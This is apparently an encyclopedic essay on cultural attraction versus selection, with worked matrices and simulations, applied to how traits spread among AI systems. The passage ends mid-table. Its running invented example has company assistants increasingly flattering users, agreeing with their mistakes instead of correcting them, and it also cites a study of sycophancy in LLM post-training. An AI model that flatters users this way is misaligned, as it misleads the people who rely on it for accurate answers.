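# Whether cultural attraction and selection are rival or complementary explanations of AI trait change

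## AI traits, populations and the two ways a trait can become common

Selection and attraction are two explanations from the study of human culture for how a trait becomes common in a population. Under selection, a trait spreads because its carriers leave more copies than others do. Under attraction, as scholars of culture commonly use the term, a trait spreads because copying errs in a consistent direction, so copies tend to acquire the trait whatever the original was like. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about how the two relate. The question also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because people copy, retrain, rewrite and replace AI systems, and any of these steps can pass on or alter a trait.

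In this invented example, a company runs several thousand assistants, each a language model with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behavior. When a user makes a mistake, some assistants correct it and others flatter the user by agreeing. The company replaces all the assistants in rounds, deriving each new prompt from an old one. Over four successive rounds, the share of assistants that flatter is 10%, 20%, 36% and 56%.

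Selection could produce that rise if users give flattering assistants better ratings and the company copies the prompts of well-rated assistants more often, word for word. Suppose a flattering assistant leaves 2.25 successors for every one that a correcting assistant leaves. If the first round has 10 flatterers and 90 correctors, the flatterers leave 22.5 successors and the correctors leave 90, so flatterers make up 20% of the second round. At the same ratio, their share rises to 36% in the third round and about 56% in the fourth, even though no prompt has changed.

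In the biased-transformation story, a company ignores ratings and gives every assistant exactly one successor, but it has a language model reword each prompt, and the rewording tends towards warm and agreeable phrasing. This turns some correcting prompts into flattering ones, but never the reverse. It changes 10 of every 90 correcting prompts (11%) in the first step, 16 of 80 (20%) in the second and 20 of 64 (31%) in the third. The bias has to grow at each step, perhaps because the company asks for a friendlier tone each time. The four percentages are the same as before, even though flattering assistants were not copied more often than correcting ones.

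### The basic terms

A trait is a feature that can differ between members of a population, such as how an assistant responds to a user's mistake. A variant is one form of a trait, such as agreeing with the mistake or correcting it. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (Mesoudi, 2017), a review of research on cultural evolution, uses them interchangeably for whatever information people pass on. This report separates them because the question is always why one variant becomes more common relative to another.

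*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) defines a population as a collection of fairly independent items of different types whose frequencies change over time. The items can be people, beliefs, pots, prompts or sentences. Transmission is any process by which earlier items give rise to later ones that resemble them to some degree. Examples include copying a file, retelling a story and training a model on another model's text.

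Selection is change that occurs because people or circumstances lead to some variants being copied, kept or chosen more often than others. It needs no intention. A listener who simply forgets the dull stories and repeats the lively ones produces the same change in frequencies as one who deliberates, a point that Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) make in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*

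Biased transformation is change that occurs because transmission alters variants in a consistent direction. Its clearest difference from selection is that, as Acerbi and Mesoudi explain, the strength of selection depends on how much variation the population contains, whereas transformation works regardless. If every one of the company's assistants corrected mistakes, no pattern of ratings could produce a flattering assistant, because there would be none to copy, but a rewording slanted toward flattery could produce hundreds in a single round.

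Random drift is change that occurs because some items happen, by luck, to leave more descendants than others. Mesoudi gives first names as a human trait whose changes fit this pattern. In a small population, luck can look like a trend. Suppose the company ran only twenty assistants, two of them flatterers, and made twenty new prompts, each an exact copy of an old one picked at random. Flatterers would at least double their share in about 13% of cases and vanish in about 12%. Among several thousand assistants, a jump of that size by luck is practically impossible.

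An attractor is a type around which items cluster over time. The word describes that outcome without naming a cause. Dan Sperber, the cognitive anthropologist who introduced it, called an attractor an abstract statistical construct, comparable to a mutation rate (quoted in Buskell's *What are cultural attractors?*, 2017). A type can be an attractor without anyone finding it appealing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out. If an engineering problem has only a few workable solutions and they are easy to find, those solutions will keep turning up whether or not anyone likes them.

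The causes are called factors of attraction. They are features of the learner or its surroundings that make transmission favour some types over others. An experiment by Xu and colleagues, which Acerbi and Mesoudi describe, shows how factors and attractors are related. The first participant in a chain of 13 learned made-up words paired at random with shades of colour, and each later participant learned the pairings that the previous one had produced. Each person changed the pairings a little, and the words gradually settled on the colour groupings found in real languages. These groupings are the attractors, and the factor that produced them is the human colour vision the participants shared.

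Factors can lie in the surroundings as well as in the mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of dry stone walling, where gravity and the shapes of the local stone lead wallers in many countries to similar techniques without close imitation. In the invented company, the rewording model's tendency towards warm phrasing is a factor in the learner, and the request for a friendlier tone is a factor in the surroundings.

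Writers sometimes use "attractor" in senses other than clustering. Buskell found four uses: a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive, a point where variants cluster, a variant whose share is rising, and a state at which frequencies settle. There can be an attractor in one sense but not in another. For example, individuals might transform variants in a regular way but make such large jumps that no cluster forms.

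### Two senses of "attraction"

"Attraction" has a narrow and a broad sense, and part of the dispute depends on which one a writer means. The narrow sense covers only biased transformation. The broad sense, which Acerbi and Mesoudi call "extended", covers any process that makes some types of item more probable than others over time, whether by copying or by transformation.

Claidière and colleagues give the fullest statement of the broad sense. They use a table of each type's average effect on the numbers of every type to present selection as a special case of attraction, and they define an attractor as "any type whose relative frequency tends to increase over time". On that definition, flattery is an attractor in both of the company's stories, even the first, in which every copy is exact. In the narrow sense, the first story contains no attraction. The question "was it selection or attraction?"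 is therefore sensible in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense, where selection is a kind of attraction.

The same scholars have used both senses of "attraction", which adds to the confusion. Acerbi and Mesoudi point to a 2007 model by Claidière and Sperber in which novices copy how much a light smoker smokes and then shift, each on their own, towards either no cigarettes or 25 a day. In that model, the choice of whom to copy is selection, the later shift is attraction, and the two are separate forces. Even the 2014 paper starts with the narrow sense, in which attraction is the convergence that follows when people transform different inputs in similar ways, and then widens the term. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, gives this ambiguity as a reason to replace the word with "biased transformation". The substitution seems sensible because it stops people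 from disagreeing only about a label, though it does not settle which process matters more.

### The populations in which an AI trait can change

An AI trait can change in at least five kinds of population, which differ in what counts as a member and in how the trait is passed on.

- The possible outputs of a model in training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat each pairing of a prompt with a response as a member of a population, and the probability that the model produces it as its frequency. Each training step makes some pairings more probable and others less. One trait they followed was sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarded it only for being correct, and measured how far a wrong suggestion pulled its answers.

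- Successive versions of a model. A developer might train a new release partly on text that the previous release wrote, and a habit of flattery could travel with the text. The checkpoints that engineers save during a single training run form a similar line on a smaller scale.

- Agents whose prompts people or programs copy. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of twenty agents that ran on one language model and differed only in their system prompts. The agents answered arithmetic problems for simulated money. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with a prompt that the language model had rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

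- Texts that models pass to one another. Perez and colleagues (2024), whose study Pilgrim and colleagues discuss, followed stories as language models handed them on through social networks. The members of this population are the stories, and the set-up included no selection among them.

- Rival products among which users choose. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each relying on one of three commercial models with an instruction to act either selfishly or for the group. The assistants played games in which private and common interest conflict. Each user then compared results with a random peer and was more likely to adopt that peer's model and instruction the better the peer had done. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise describes people's choice among algorithms as an evolutionary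 selection process.

These cases differ a good deal in how much room they leave for each process. A model rewrites a story each time it passes it on, so there are many chances for a consistent slant to affect it. A user who switches to a competitor's assistant gets the product as the vendor built it, so any change in the market that comes from switching alone is selection. The simulated market allows both selection, through the rule that picks the parent, and biased transformation, through the rewriting of the parent's prompt.

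### Where the debate began

The selection side of the debate grew out of population genetics, the mathematics of how gene frequencies change. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman adapted it to culture in 1981, and Boyd and Richerson (1985) followed with *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, which covers biased transmission and guided variation in separate chapters. Under biased transmission, learners prefer some variants or some teachers to others. In its simplest form, direct bias, a learner compares the available variants and adopts the one that seems best. Under guided variation, a learner takes a variant from anyone, improves it by trial and error, and passes on the improved version.

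Direct bias changes how common a variant is without changing the variant itself, so later writers class it as cultural selection, though Boyd and Richerson were reluctant to use that term. The book that founded the "selection" school also described a process of transformation, guided variation, which changes the variant itself. The school's later work gave that process much less attention.

Sperber came to the subject from anthropology and psychology. Sperber's (1996) *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* lists the assumptions he meant to overturn: that culture consists of specific units, that these units replicate with occasional variations, and that selection among the variations is the main force in cultural change. His targets included the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had proposed "memes" as cultural counterparts of genes. Sperber argued that imitation and communication normally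 transform what they transmit, and that replication, if it happens at all, is the limiting case in which nothing changes.

The story of Cinderella has survived for generations, although no narrator repeats it word for word and small errors should gradually destroy it. Sperber's explanation, as Acerbi and Mesoudi present it, is that narrators rebuild the tale each time and tend to change it in the same direction, towards features that are easy to remember, such as the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother. A tradition can therefore be stable even if no one copies it exactly.

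Scholars disagree about whether Sperber's process was new. Acerbi and Mesoudi hold that narrow attraction and guided variation are identical. Buskell objects that guided variation assumes the learner first makes a faithful copy and then modifies it, whereas Sperber's transformations happen during learning itself. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, add that guided variation leads towards improvement, while the transformations they study need not improve anything. These differences matter for explaining how learners' minds work, but they matter less for counting variants, because a correcting prompt that ends up flattering has changed its type whether the change came during the rewording or in a later edit. Claidière and colleagues list guided variation as one kind of constructive process, and it is reasonable to treat it as one kind of biased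 transformation.

Since then the two schools have moved closer. In 2015, Acerbi and Mesoudi found no real theoretical conflict between them, only a difference of focus, and *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) names both selection and repeated reconstruction as possible histories behind a cultural trait. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the two explanations with a folktale that has one especially memorable version. A selectionist would say that tellers who have heard several versions tend to take the memorable one as their model. An attractionist would say that tellers construct their own version, and that memory pulls it towards the memorable form. Memory may well have both effects. According to the same entry, scholars now commonly agree that selection and attraction can each play a part in cultural evolution, but still debate their relative importance and how they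 fit together.

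## The view that selection is one kind of attraction

Claidière and colleagues (2014) proposed to settle the dispute by treating selection as a special case of attraction. They argue that it therefore makes little sense to ask which of the two matters more, and that the better question is "what part of attraction, if any, is due to selection".

### Four frameworks, one inside another

The argument begins with four frameworks for explaining change, adapted from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Each framework adds a condition to the previous one.

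- Populational: culture is a population of items whose types become more or less common.
- Evolutionary: the frequencies at one time depend largely on the frequencies at earlier times.
- Selectional: the population renews itself by reproduction. Its members vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some members leave more offspring than others.
- Replicative: offspring resemble their parents because something replicates, as genes do. Dawkins's theory of memes belongs here.

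Suppose the company reset its share of flattering assistants each quarter to match a competitor's product. The assistants would form a population but not an evolutionary one, because last quarter's share would not affect this quarter's. They would become an evolutionary population if the company derived new prompts from old ones.

Claidière and colleagues regard all four frameworks as Darwinian, each in its own sense. They credit selectional models with substantial progress and offer their own approach as a complement. But they object that using the selectional framework means ignoring much of what people do when they learn.

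People partly copy and partly reconstruct what they learn. A student taking notes will correct a lecturer's spelling mistake instead of copying it. A child can learn the sound of "dog" more or less by imitation, but she has to infer its meaning. If she hears the word while looking at a terrier, she has to work out that it covers other breeds but not cats. How closely people try to copy also depends on their purpose. A child learning to tie her shoes does well to copy each step, whereas an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his taste from the start.

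If people only tried to preserve the traditions they received, and often failed, new versions might resemble earlier ones too little for selection to have much effect. Claidière and colleagues see two ways a tradition could still survive. People might average what they learn from several others, or all prefer to learn from the same people, so that individual errors cancel out. This would work equally well for any content. Alternatively, people might reconstruct what they receive in similar ways, as the narrators of Cinderella do, which favours particular contents. Existing selectional models can represent averaging and shared preferences about whom to learn from, but Claidière and colleagues argue that shared reconstruction needs a more general kind of model, of which selection is one case.

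### The impact matrix

They sketch such a model as a table, which they call an evolutionary causal matrix or, more plainly, an impact matrix. It has one row and one column for each type. The entry in row X and column Y is the average number of type Y items at the next step that result from each type X item now.

To find the next share of Y, multiply each entry in column Y by the current share of the type in its row, and add the results. This gives the amount of Y at the next step. Then do the same for every column and add up all the amounts. The next share of Y is the first figure divided by the second:

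next share of Y = [sum over all types X of share(X) × impact(X→Y)] ÷ [sum over all types X of share(X) × row total(X)]

Here the row total of X is the sum of the entries in its row, or the whole impact of one item of X.

Impacts include more than a parent's contribution to its offspring. Claidière and colleagues mention drinking tea and using a teacup, which encourage each other although neither descends from the other. An impact can also be negative, when items of one type reduce the number of items of another.

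The entries on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, are each type's impact on itself. Suppose all the other entries are zero. Then the only contribution to the next generation of Y comes from Y, and each row total shrinks to its diagonal entry. The formula becomes:

next share of Y = share(Y) × impact(Y→Y) ÷ [sum over all types X of share(X) × impact(X→X)]

This is the discrete replicator equation, the standard formula for pure selection. A type's share of the population grows if it multiplies faster than the population average and shrinks if it multiplies more slowly.

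Claidière and colleagues illustrate the case with two types, A and B. A has an impact of 4 on itself, B has an impact of 5 on itself, and each has an impact of 0.001 on the other. The ratio of B to A grows by about a quarter at every step, so if B starts at 1% of the population, it exceeds half after 21 steps. A doesn't die out, because B's small impact on it maintains it at about one item in a thousand. Population geneticists would recognise this as selection with a low mutation rate.

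### Two pronunciations of "data"

The paper's main example has large entries off the diagonal. English speakers borrowed the Latin word "data" and at first gave it a Latin-sounding first syllable ("dar-ta"), then more and more often an English-sounding one ("day-ta"). Claidière and colleagues imagine a community with these impacts:

| | "dar-ta" at the next step | "day-ta" at the next step |
|---|---|---|
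| Each "dar-ta" now | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" now | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation has the same impact on itself. But "day-ta" fits the sound system of English better, so people who mostly hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", while the reverse is rare.

If we start with 999 utterances of "dar-ta" and one of "day-ta", the next step has 999 × 5 + 1 × 0.1 = 4,995.1 of "dar-ta" and 999 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 4,001 of "day-ta". The share of "day-ta" therefore rises from 0.1% to 44% in one step. It reaches 61% at the second step and 78% at the fifth, after which it rises more and more slowly.

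To find where it stops, let r be the number of "day-ta" utterances for each "dar-ta". One step turns 1 "dar-ta" and r "day-ta" into 5 + 0.1r of the first and 4 + 5r of the second. The split is stable when the new ratio equals the old one:

(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 0.1r) = r

Multiplying out gives 4 + 5r = 5r + 0.1r². The 5r terms cancel, which leaves r² = 40, so r is about 6.32. "Dar-ta" therefore makes up 1/7.32, or 13.7%, of utterances, and "day-ta" makes up the other 86.3%. Claidière and colleagues reached the same split, 14% to 86%, by simulating 40 steps.

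The 5r cancels because the two diagonal entries are equal, so those entries affect how fast the community settles but not where. Where it settles depends only on the ratio of the other two entries, 4 to 0.1. Each "dar-ta" has the larger total impact, 9 against 5.1, so the Price equation, an identity that splits a change into selection and transmission, would show selection working against the winner.

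The example also shows that whether an entry counts as "near zero" depends on the size of the other entries. Dividing both 4 and 0.1 by a thousand would still leave the community at 14% and 86%, but it would take about a thousand times longer to get there. Small off-diagonal entries are negligible when the difference between the diagonal entries is much larger than they are, as with A and B. When two variants do equally well, a very slight bias in transmission can decide the result.

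The paper defines an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase, so which type counts as the attractor can depend on the starting point. Starting from almost no "day-ta", the attractor is "day-ta". But if everyone said "day-ta" to begin with, the same matrix would raise "dar-ta" from nothing to 14%, and "dar-ta" would satisfy the definition. A rising share and a settled state, two of the senses of "attractor" that Buskell distinguished, are therefore not equivalent. A later paper, *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018), avoids the problem by requiring an attractor's frequency to be relatively high and stable, which makes "day-ta" the attractor from either starting point.

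### Flattery in the matrix

The two histories of the flattering assistants fit into matrices of the same form. The first history, in which people copy prompts word for word, looks like this:

| Pure selection | Flattering in the next round | Correcting in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Each flattering assistant now | 2.25 | 0 |
| Each correcting assistant now | 0 | 1 |

Applying this one matrix three times reproduces the whole rise from 10% to 56%.

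In the second history, the change comes from the rewording of prompts:

| Pure transformation, first step | Flattering in the next round | Correcting in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Each flattering assistant now | 1 | 0 |
| Each correcting assistant now | 0.11 | 0.89 |

This matrix gives the same 20% in the second round, but its bottom row has to change at each later step because the rewording becomes more biased. If the matrix stayed fixed, the shares would be 10%, 20%, 29% and 37%.

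Claidière and colleagues say that a selected trait is an attractor that owes its higher frequency mostly to its impact on its own type. Comparing the diagonal entries of these matrices is not enough to identify such a trait. In the transformation matrix, the diagonal entry is 1 for flattering assistants and 0.89 for correcting ones, but nobody copied flattering assistants more often than correcting ones. The entry for correcting assistants is lower only because some of their successors changed type.

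When the entries count descendants, the rows give a cleaner test. The row totals show relative success, or how many descendants each variant leaves compared with the other. They are 2.25 and 1 in the first matrix and equal in the second. The split within a row shows the conversion rate, which is the share of one variant's descendants that turn out to be the other variant. For correcting assistants, this rate is zero in the first matrix and 11% in the second. The matrix can therefore represent both processes separately, provided that someone knows which item descended from which.

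That proviso fails for some of the paper's other examples, including one that mimics conformity, the tendency to adopt whatever most people do. Each type has an impact of 1 on itself and −0.1 on the other type, so a 60% majority grows to 62% at the next step and takes over completely by the ninth. A negative number of descendants is meaningless, so the rows no longer give a success rate and a conversion rate. Acerbi and Mesoudi class conformity as selection-like, for the same reason as direct bias. In this matrix, though, it works through the entries off the diagonal, where Claidière and colleagues put everything that is not selection. Claidière and colleagues may therefore assign a smaller part of attraction to selection than a selectionist would.

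The paper describes the matrix as a rudimentary sketch meant to sharpen intuitions, and as inadequate as a formal tool for modelling attraction. The matrix does establish the intended mathematical point, that pure selection can be written as a special case of a more general rule.

### Does attraction explain anything?

If every type that tends to increase is an attractor, then calling flattery an attractor adds nothing to the fact that flattery is increasing. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse complained in 1996 of "a certain tautology" in Sperber's original account, and the broad definition of 2014 strengthened this objection. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that attraction in this sense means any directional change, so it hardly differs from what others already call cultural evolution. They add that generality is not a virtue in itself. Population geneticists, for example, benefit from a less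 general approach because they can reasonably assume that genes are copied with high fidelity.

The philosopher Lewens (2024) makes a similar point in *Cultural selection* about a study by Olivier Morin, a member of Sperber's school, which asked whether the history of Renaissance portraits was consistent with attraction. Lewens replies that the concept of attraction is so broad that it is hard to see what history could be inconsistent with it.

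Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that the critics have mistaken attractors for an explanation, when they are the thing to be explained. They liken an attractor to a life expectancy or a centre of gravity. A low life expectancy does not cause anyone's death, but it is a fact about a population, and people can look for its causes. In the same way, the clustering of many tellings around one version of Little Red Riding Hood is a fact that has to be explained by factors of attraction, and a claim about a factor can turn out to be false.

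The charge has been compared to an old complaint about natural selection. The philosopher Karl Popper once worried that "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive. The usual answer is that biologists also make a separate claim in each case about why a certain feature was an advantage in certain conditions, and evidence can count against that claim.

Two examples show how this works for culture. Many people believe that genetically modified food is a health risk, and Scott-Phillips and colleagues treat the belief as an attractor. They propose intuitive biology as the factor, in particular a disposition to think that living things have fixed essences and purposes, but admit that this explanation came after the fact. Morin's work on portraits involves a prediction. A direct gaze catches people's attention more than an averted one, so where painters are free to choose, portraits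 should drift towards sitters who look at the viewer. The best places to check are traditions in which a norm about gaze relaxed. Portraits from Renaissance Europe and Joseon Korea both show the expected trend, though it is gradual and far from universal.

The reply succeeds against the charge of circularity. Psychologists can measure a preference for direct gaze without looking at the history of painting, and the portraits might have shown no trend. A comparable claim about the company would be that its rewording model makes neutral prompts more agreeable. Engineers could check this by giving the model neutral prompts, without knowing how the share of flatterers has changed.

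This view does less well against the complaint that the concept of attraction is too broad. In these examples, the factors provide all of the explanation, and the word "attraction" is only a placeholder for them. Identifying a factor also doesn't show how it acts. A liking for direct gaze could lead painters to copy the portraits that already had it, which is selection, or to turn the sitter's eyes a little further towards the viewer than their teachers had, which is biased transformation. Morin (2016) accepts in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that his study cannot tell these apart. This is a large gap for someone who wants to know why a trait spread, and the broad concept gives no reason to fill it, since both processes count as attraction.

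The 2018 paper does not use "attraction" consistently either. Its glossary defines attraction as the probabilistic favouring of some types over others, which includes selection, but its main text describes it as the cumulative effect of biased transformations, which excludes selection. The examples are more persuasive under the second definition, because the authors also say that the signature of a factor is the transformation it induces, but under that definition selection is not a kind of attraction.

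The comparison with natural selection is also weaker than it looks. Biologists have general results that hold across cases, such as the conditions under which selection leads organisms to behave as if they were maximising the success of their genes. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a general, formal statement of what attraction leads to. In *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*, a comment on the 2018 paper, Buskell finds an all-encompassing theory and some well-developed case studies, but few tools in between for generating models or hypotheses. He suspects this gap is why other researchers keep "misunderstanding" the theory, as they try to extract something general enough to test. His 2017 paper, *Cultural Attractor Theory and Explanation*, reconstructs it as a theory of forces.

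### Faithful copying as a limiting case

Claidière and Sperber (2024) later proposed a different way to unify the two approaches. In *Cultural Attractors*, their entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they suggest that one might treat faithful transmission as a limiting case of attraction. In that case, transformations away from an attractor are too rare to threaten a trait's stability but frequent enough to supply new variants for selection, as mutations do in genetics.

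Morin's analogy of a faulty photocopier helps show why one might think of copying this way. The machine makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the page eventually turns black. From then on the machine seems to work perfectly, because a copy of a black page is a black page. The same mechanism distorts some inputs and preserves others. Medieval scribes worked somewhat like this. Many of their errors began as attempts to correct the text, and the same habit must often have restored the right reading.

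The photocopier analogy helps explain how traditions such as folktales can pass accurately from one person to another even though nobody has a general talent for accurate copying. It fits verbatim copying less well. The photocopier reproduces only one page faithfully and eventually turns every other page into that one, whereas a program that duplicates a system prompt copies a flattering prompt as faithfully as a correcting one. Under the proposal, every prompt would then be its own attractor, and different inputs would never converge. One can use the term this way, but it would no longer imply the convergence that gave attraction its name.

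A more important limit is that the proposal brings faithful copying under attraction, and copying is not the same as selection. If every assistant left one exact copy of itself, the share of flatterers would stay at 10%. The share rises in the first history because flattering assistants leave more copies, and copying fidelity does not explain that difference. Claidière and Sperber seem to accept this, since in their proposal selection still acts on the variants that rare transformations supply. The 2024 proposal is therefore weaker than the 2014 claim, and so easier to accept.

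### Whether the two can still compete

On the broad definition, selection is one kind of attraction, so the two are not alternative explanations of a trait change. Selection can still compete with the other kinds of attraction, above all biased transformation, just as arson and faulty wiring can be rival explanations of a particular fire even though both cause fires.

Claidière and colleagues prefer to ask what part of attraction is due to selection, which assumes that some other part may not be. They expect the answer to differ from case to case. They suggest that reproductive success probably matters more for the sounds of words than for their meanings, and less for recently borrowed words such as "data" than for native ones. These claims are about the relative weight of two processes, and evidence could show them to be wrong. Claidière and Sperber likewise say that the two approaches make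 distinct, testable predictions about how items pass between individuals and spread through a population, even though attraction theorists and selectionists still disagree about the nature of transmission.

The company's two histories are rivals in this sense. Both matrices belong to the same general class, and both raise the share of flattering prompts from 10% to 20%. But in the first history, none of the flattering prompts in the new round has a correcting parent, while in the second, half do. A log of each prompt's parent would rule out at least one of the histories.

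## The view that they are two processes acting together

The company could copy the prompts of well-rated assistants more often and also have a language model reword every copy. Acerbi and Mesoudi expect most human traits to change through a similar mix of selection and biased transformation. They regard these as distinct processes that do not exclude each other and whose contributions differ from case to case. Mesoudi later wrote that there should be no debate over which of the two characterises cultural evolution, because both do, and that their relative weight is an empirical question.

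Mesoudi was answering two groups of scholars. One holds that if transformation plays a real part in cultural change, then culture is not Darwinian, or models borrowed from population genetics are the wrong tools for studying it. The other has tried to reduce transformation to selection. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd did so in 2002 with a model of beliefs about the moon, which Acerbi and Mesoudi describe. The beliefs range from "the moon is a being with wishes" to "the moon is a big rock". Beliefs in between are less coherent, so people who learn one tend to shift it towards the nearer extreme. If learners are even slightly more likely to copy people near the "rock" extreme, everyone ends up there, however strongly the other extreme attracts, provided that at least one person starts with a belief close enough to "rock" to shift towards it.

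Claidière and Sperber replied that this result holds only if learners prefer to copy beliefs at one of the extremes and anyone within range of an extreme is always drawn to it. If transformation is only probable, the relative strength of the two processes affects the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi find the reply more convincing than the original model, but they doubt that models alone can show how the processes combine in real cultures.

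### How the weights differ between domains

Acerbi and Mesoudi begin with how faithfully people copy. Parents usually give a child an existing name unchanged, while a storyteller rebuilds a story at each telling. How closely a learner must copy depends largely on what they could work out alone. Someone who gets nine of the ten moves of a Windsor knot right ends up with a tangle and can't tell from it how close they came. Acerbi and Mesoudi think most modern technology is like this, so it persists only if people copy it closely.

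An experiment by Flynn and Smith, which they cite, supports part of this. Adults watched someone get a reward out of a box through a series of actions, some of them useless. When the experimenter demonstrated, the adults copied the useless actions even if the box was transparent and they could see these did nothing. When another participant demonstrated, they dropped the useless actions with the transparent box but kept them with an opaque one. People seem to copy more faithfully when the technique is opaque or the teacher has some authority.

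Mesoudi suggests from cases like these, as a rough guide, that selection should predominate where the successful variants are unintuitive or beyond what one person could discover, as in science, modern technology and complex political institutions. Biased transformation should predominate where people find the successful variants natural or could easily reinvent them, as in folk tales, folk medicine and tastes in food.

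Different processes can also explain different features of a single trait. Acerbi and Mesoudi give the example of Dracula. Undead beings combine familiar human features with a few impossible ones, which makes them easy to remember and to reinvent. This helps to explain why so many stories contain ghosts, zombies and vampires, but Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that we need selection to explain why Dracula became so much more popular than the rest.

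### A model in which both processes push the same way

Mesoudi built two simulations to show what each process does. In the first, each of n people has a trait with a value from 0 to 100. The values start close to 10, and both processes favour higher ones. At every step, n new people replace the old ones, and each newcomer acquires a value in two stages.

1. The newcomer picks someone from the previous step to copy. With probability s, this is the person with the highest value. Otherwise it is a person chosen at random.
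2. The newcomer adds a random number to the copied value. This number is the sum of two draws, one from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one from an exponential distribution, which is never negative and has a mean of β.

The first stage is selection, with strength s. The second stage contains biased transformation, with strength β. If β is zero, the alterations are errors that are as likely to lower the value as to raise it. If β is above zero, they tend to raise the value, although any one of them can still lower it.

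Either process alone takes the population to the maximum. With selection alone, copying errors occasionally produce a value above the current best, which people then copy. With transformation alone, people copy at random, but the values still rise gradually. Raising s or β speeds the rise, and the two processes can also work together. A rise to the maximum is therefore not evidence for one process over the other, and Mesoudi considers the shape of the curve unreliable evidence too.

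When both processes act, population size matters, but less than it does under selection alone. Under selection alone, β is zero and everyone copies the best person, so the best value rises at each step by the size of the largest upward error. That error averages about 1.5 among ten people, 2.5 among a hundred and 3.2 among a thousand, because larger populations contain more errors to choose from. Under attraction alone, with everyone copying at random and β at 1, the average value rises by about 1 at each step, whether there are ten people or a million.

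Mesoudi suggests using this difference as a test. Some studies have found that larger populations have more complex technology, which would point to selection, while a study of folk tales found no effect of population size, which would point to transformation. The test requires good estimates of how many people were in contact in the past, which researchers often lack. A company could apply it more easily because it knows how many assistants it runs. If flattery spreads because ratings favor wording that arose by chance, it should spread faster when the company runs more assistants.

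### A model in which they pull apart

In the second simulation, the processes favour different traits. Trait X is intuitive but has no practical value, while three lineages of useful traits, A, B and C, have five levels each. A person has to know one level before learning the next, and each level is more useful than the one before. At any level, C is more useful than B, and B more useful than A. For example, X might be a folk remedy that makes sense to people but does not work, and the lineages might be herbal medicine, modern drugs and surgery.

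People live in separate groups (three groups of ten in the runs that Mesoudi shows). They copy the most useful trait in their own group with probability s and a random member's trait otherwise. They then keep the trait, slip one level back towards X or move one level further out. Biased transformation makes slipping back more likely. If β is 1, the chance of slipping is about 46% and the chance of improving is about 6%. Finally, some people may migrate to another group and take their traits with them.

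| Processes at work | Result |
|---|---|
| Biased transformation alone | Every group settles on X |
| Selection alone | Each group reaches the top of one lineage, and groups can end up in different lineages |
| Selection and some migration | Every group reaches the top of lineage C |
| Selection and biased transformation | Useful traditions build up for a while, then revert to X |

In the first and third results, simulated societies come to share a trait when people copy what works and occasionally move between groups. This weakens an inference attraction theorists sometimes make, that a trait shared by separate societies is evidence of biased transformation. Mesoudi recommends looking at the trait's history, because selection should leave a trail of earlier, less effective versions, whereas convergence on an intuitive trait should not.

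The last result has no counterpart in the simpler model. A group improves along one lineage, loses its gains and may later improve along a different one. This is probably because copies get worse more often than they improve, so a group of ten loses its best version whenever nobody happens to preserve it. An observer would see traditions rise and fall even though people's preferences and learning habits had stayed the same. The same could happen at the company if users rewarded assistants that correct mistakes while the rewording model tended to make answers more flattering. Engineers who saw assistants correct fewer mistakes might look for a change in the ratings when there had been none.

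Both simulations show only what could happen. In the second, Mesoudi assumed there would be one intuitive trait and that it would be useless, and he notes that the results depend on such choices. If people in different places face different conditions, biased transformation can make groups diverge instead of converge. The models also give everyone the same tendencies, although real people differ in whom they copy and in how they alter what they learn.

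### One preference can drive both

Mesoudi argues that the same preference can lead to both selection and transformation, and so objects to treating selection as the social process and transformation as the psychological one. Someone gripped by disgusting stories may choose to pass them on, which is selection, and may also make a story more disgusting when retelling it, which is biased transformation.

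Studies of how people pass on stories provide evidence for both processes. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional selection in memes*, wrote versions of urban legends that differed in how disgusting they were, and found that people preferred to pass along the most disgusting ones. Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, studied the processes separately. In one experiment, participants read stories and retold them from memory to the next person in a chain. In another, they chose which stories to read and which to pass along. The more disgusting stories survived better in both.

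Acerbi and Mesoudi class the retelling as attraction and the choosing as selection, though Eriksson and Coultas describe both as phases of selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi add that choosing seems to have had the larger effect, since the less disgusting material had vanished by the end of the chains in the choosing experiment but not in the retelling one. The comparison is loose, because choosing can eliminate a whole story at once, while forgetting may remove only some of its details.

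Few other experiments allow this comparison. In most transmission chains, people have to pass on whatever they receive, so researchers can detect transformation but not selection by choice.

Later work complicates the disgust example. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, gave the same short stories to two groups. In the first experiment, 1,080 participants retold them in chains of three. In the second, 1,200 said whether they would share them on social media, either anonymously or with friends. Each story had a neutral version and a version with one detail changed to make it negative, threatening or disgusting. In one story, for example, a hospital outbreak was caused either by one person touching another or by contaminated faeces in the toilets.

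| Changed detail | Better preserved in retelling? | More often shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | Yes |
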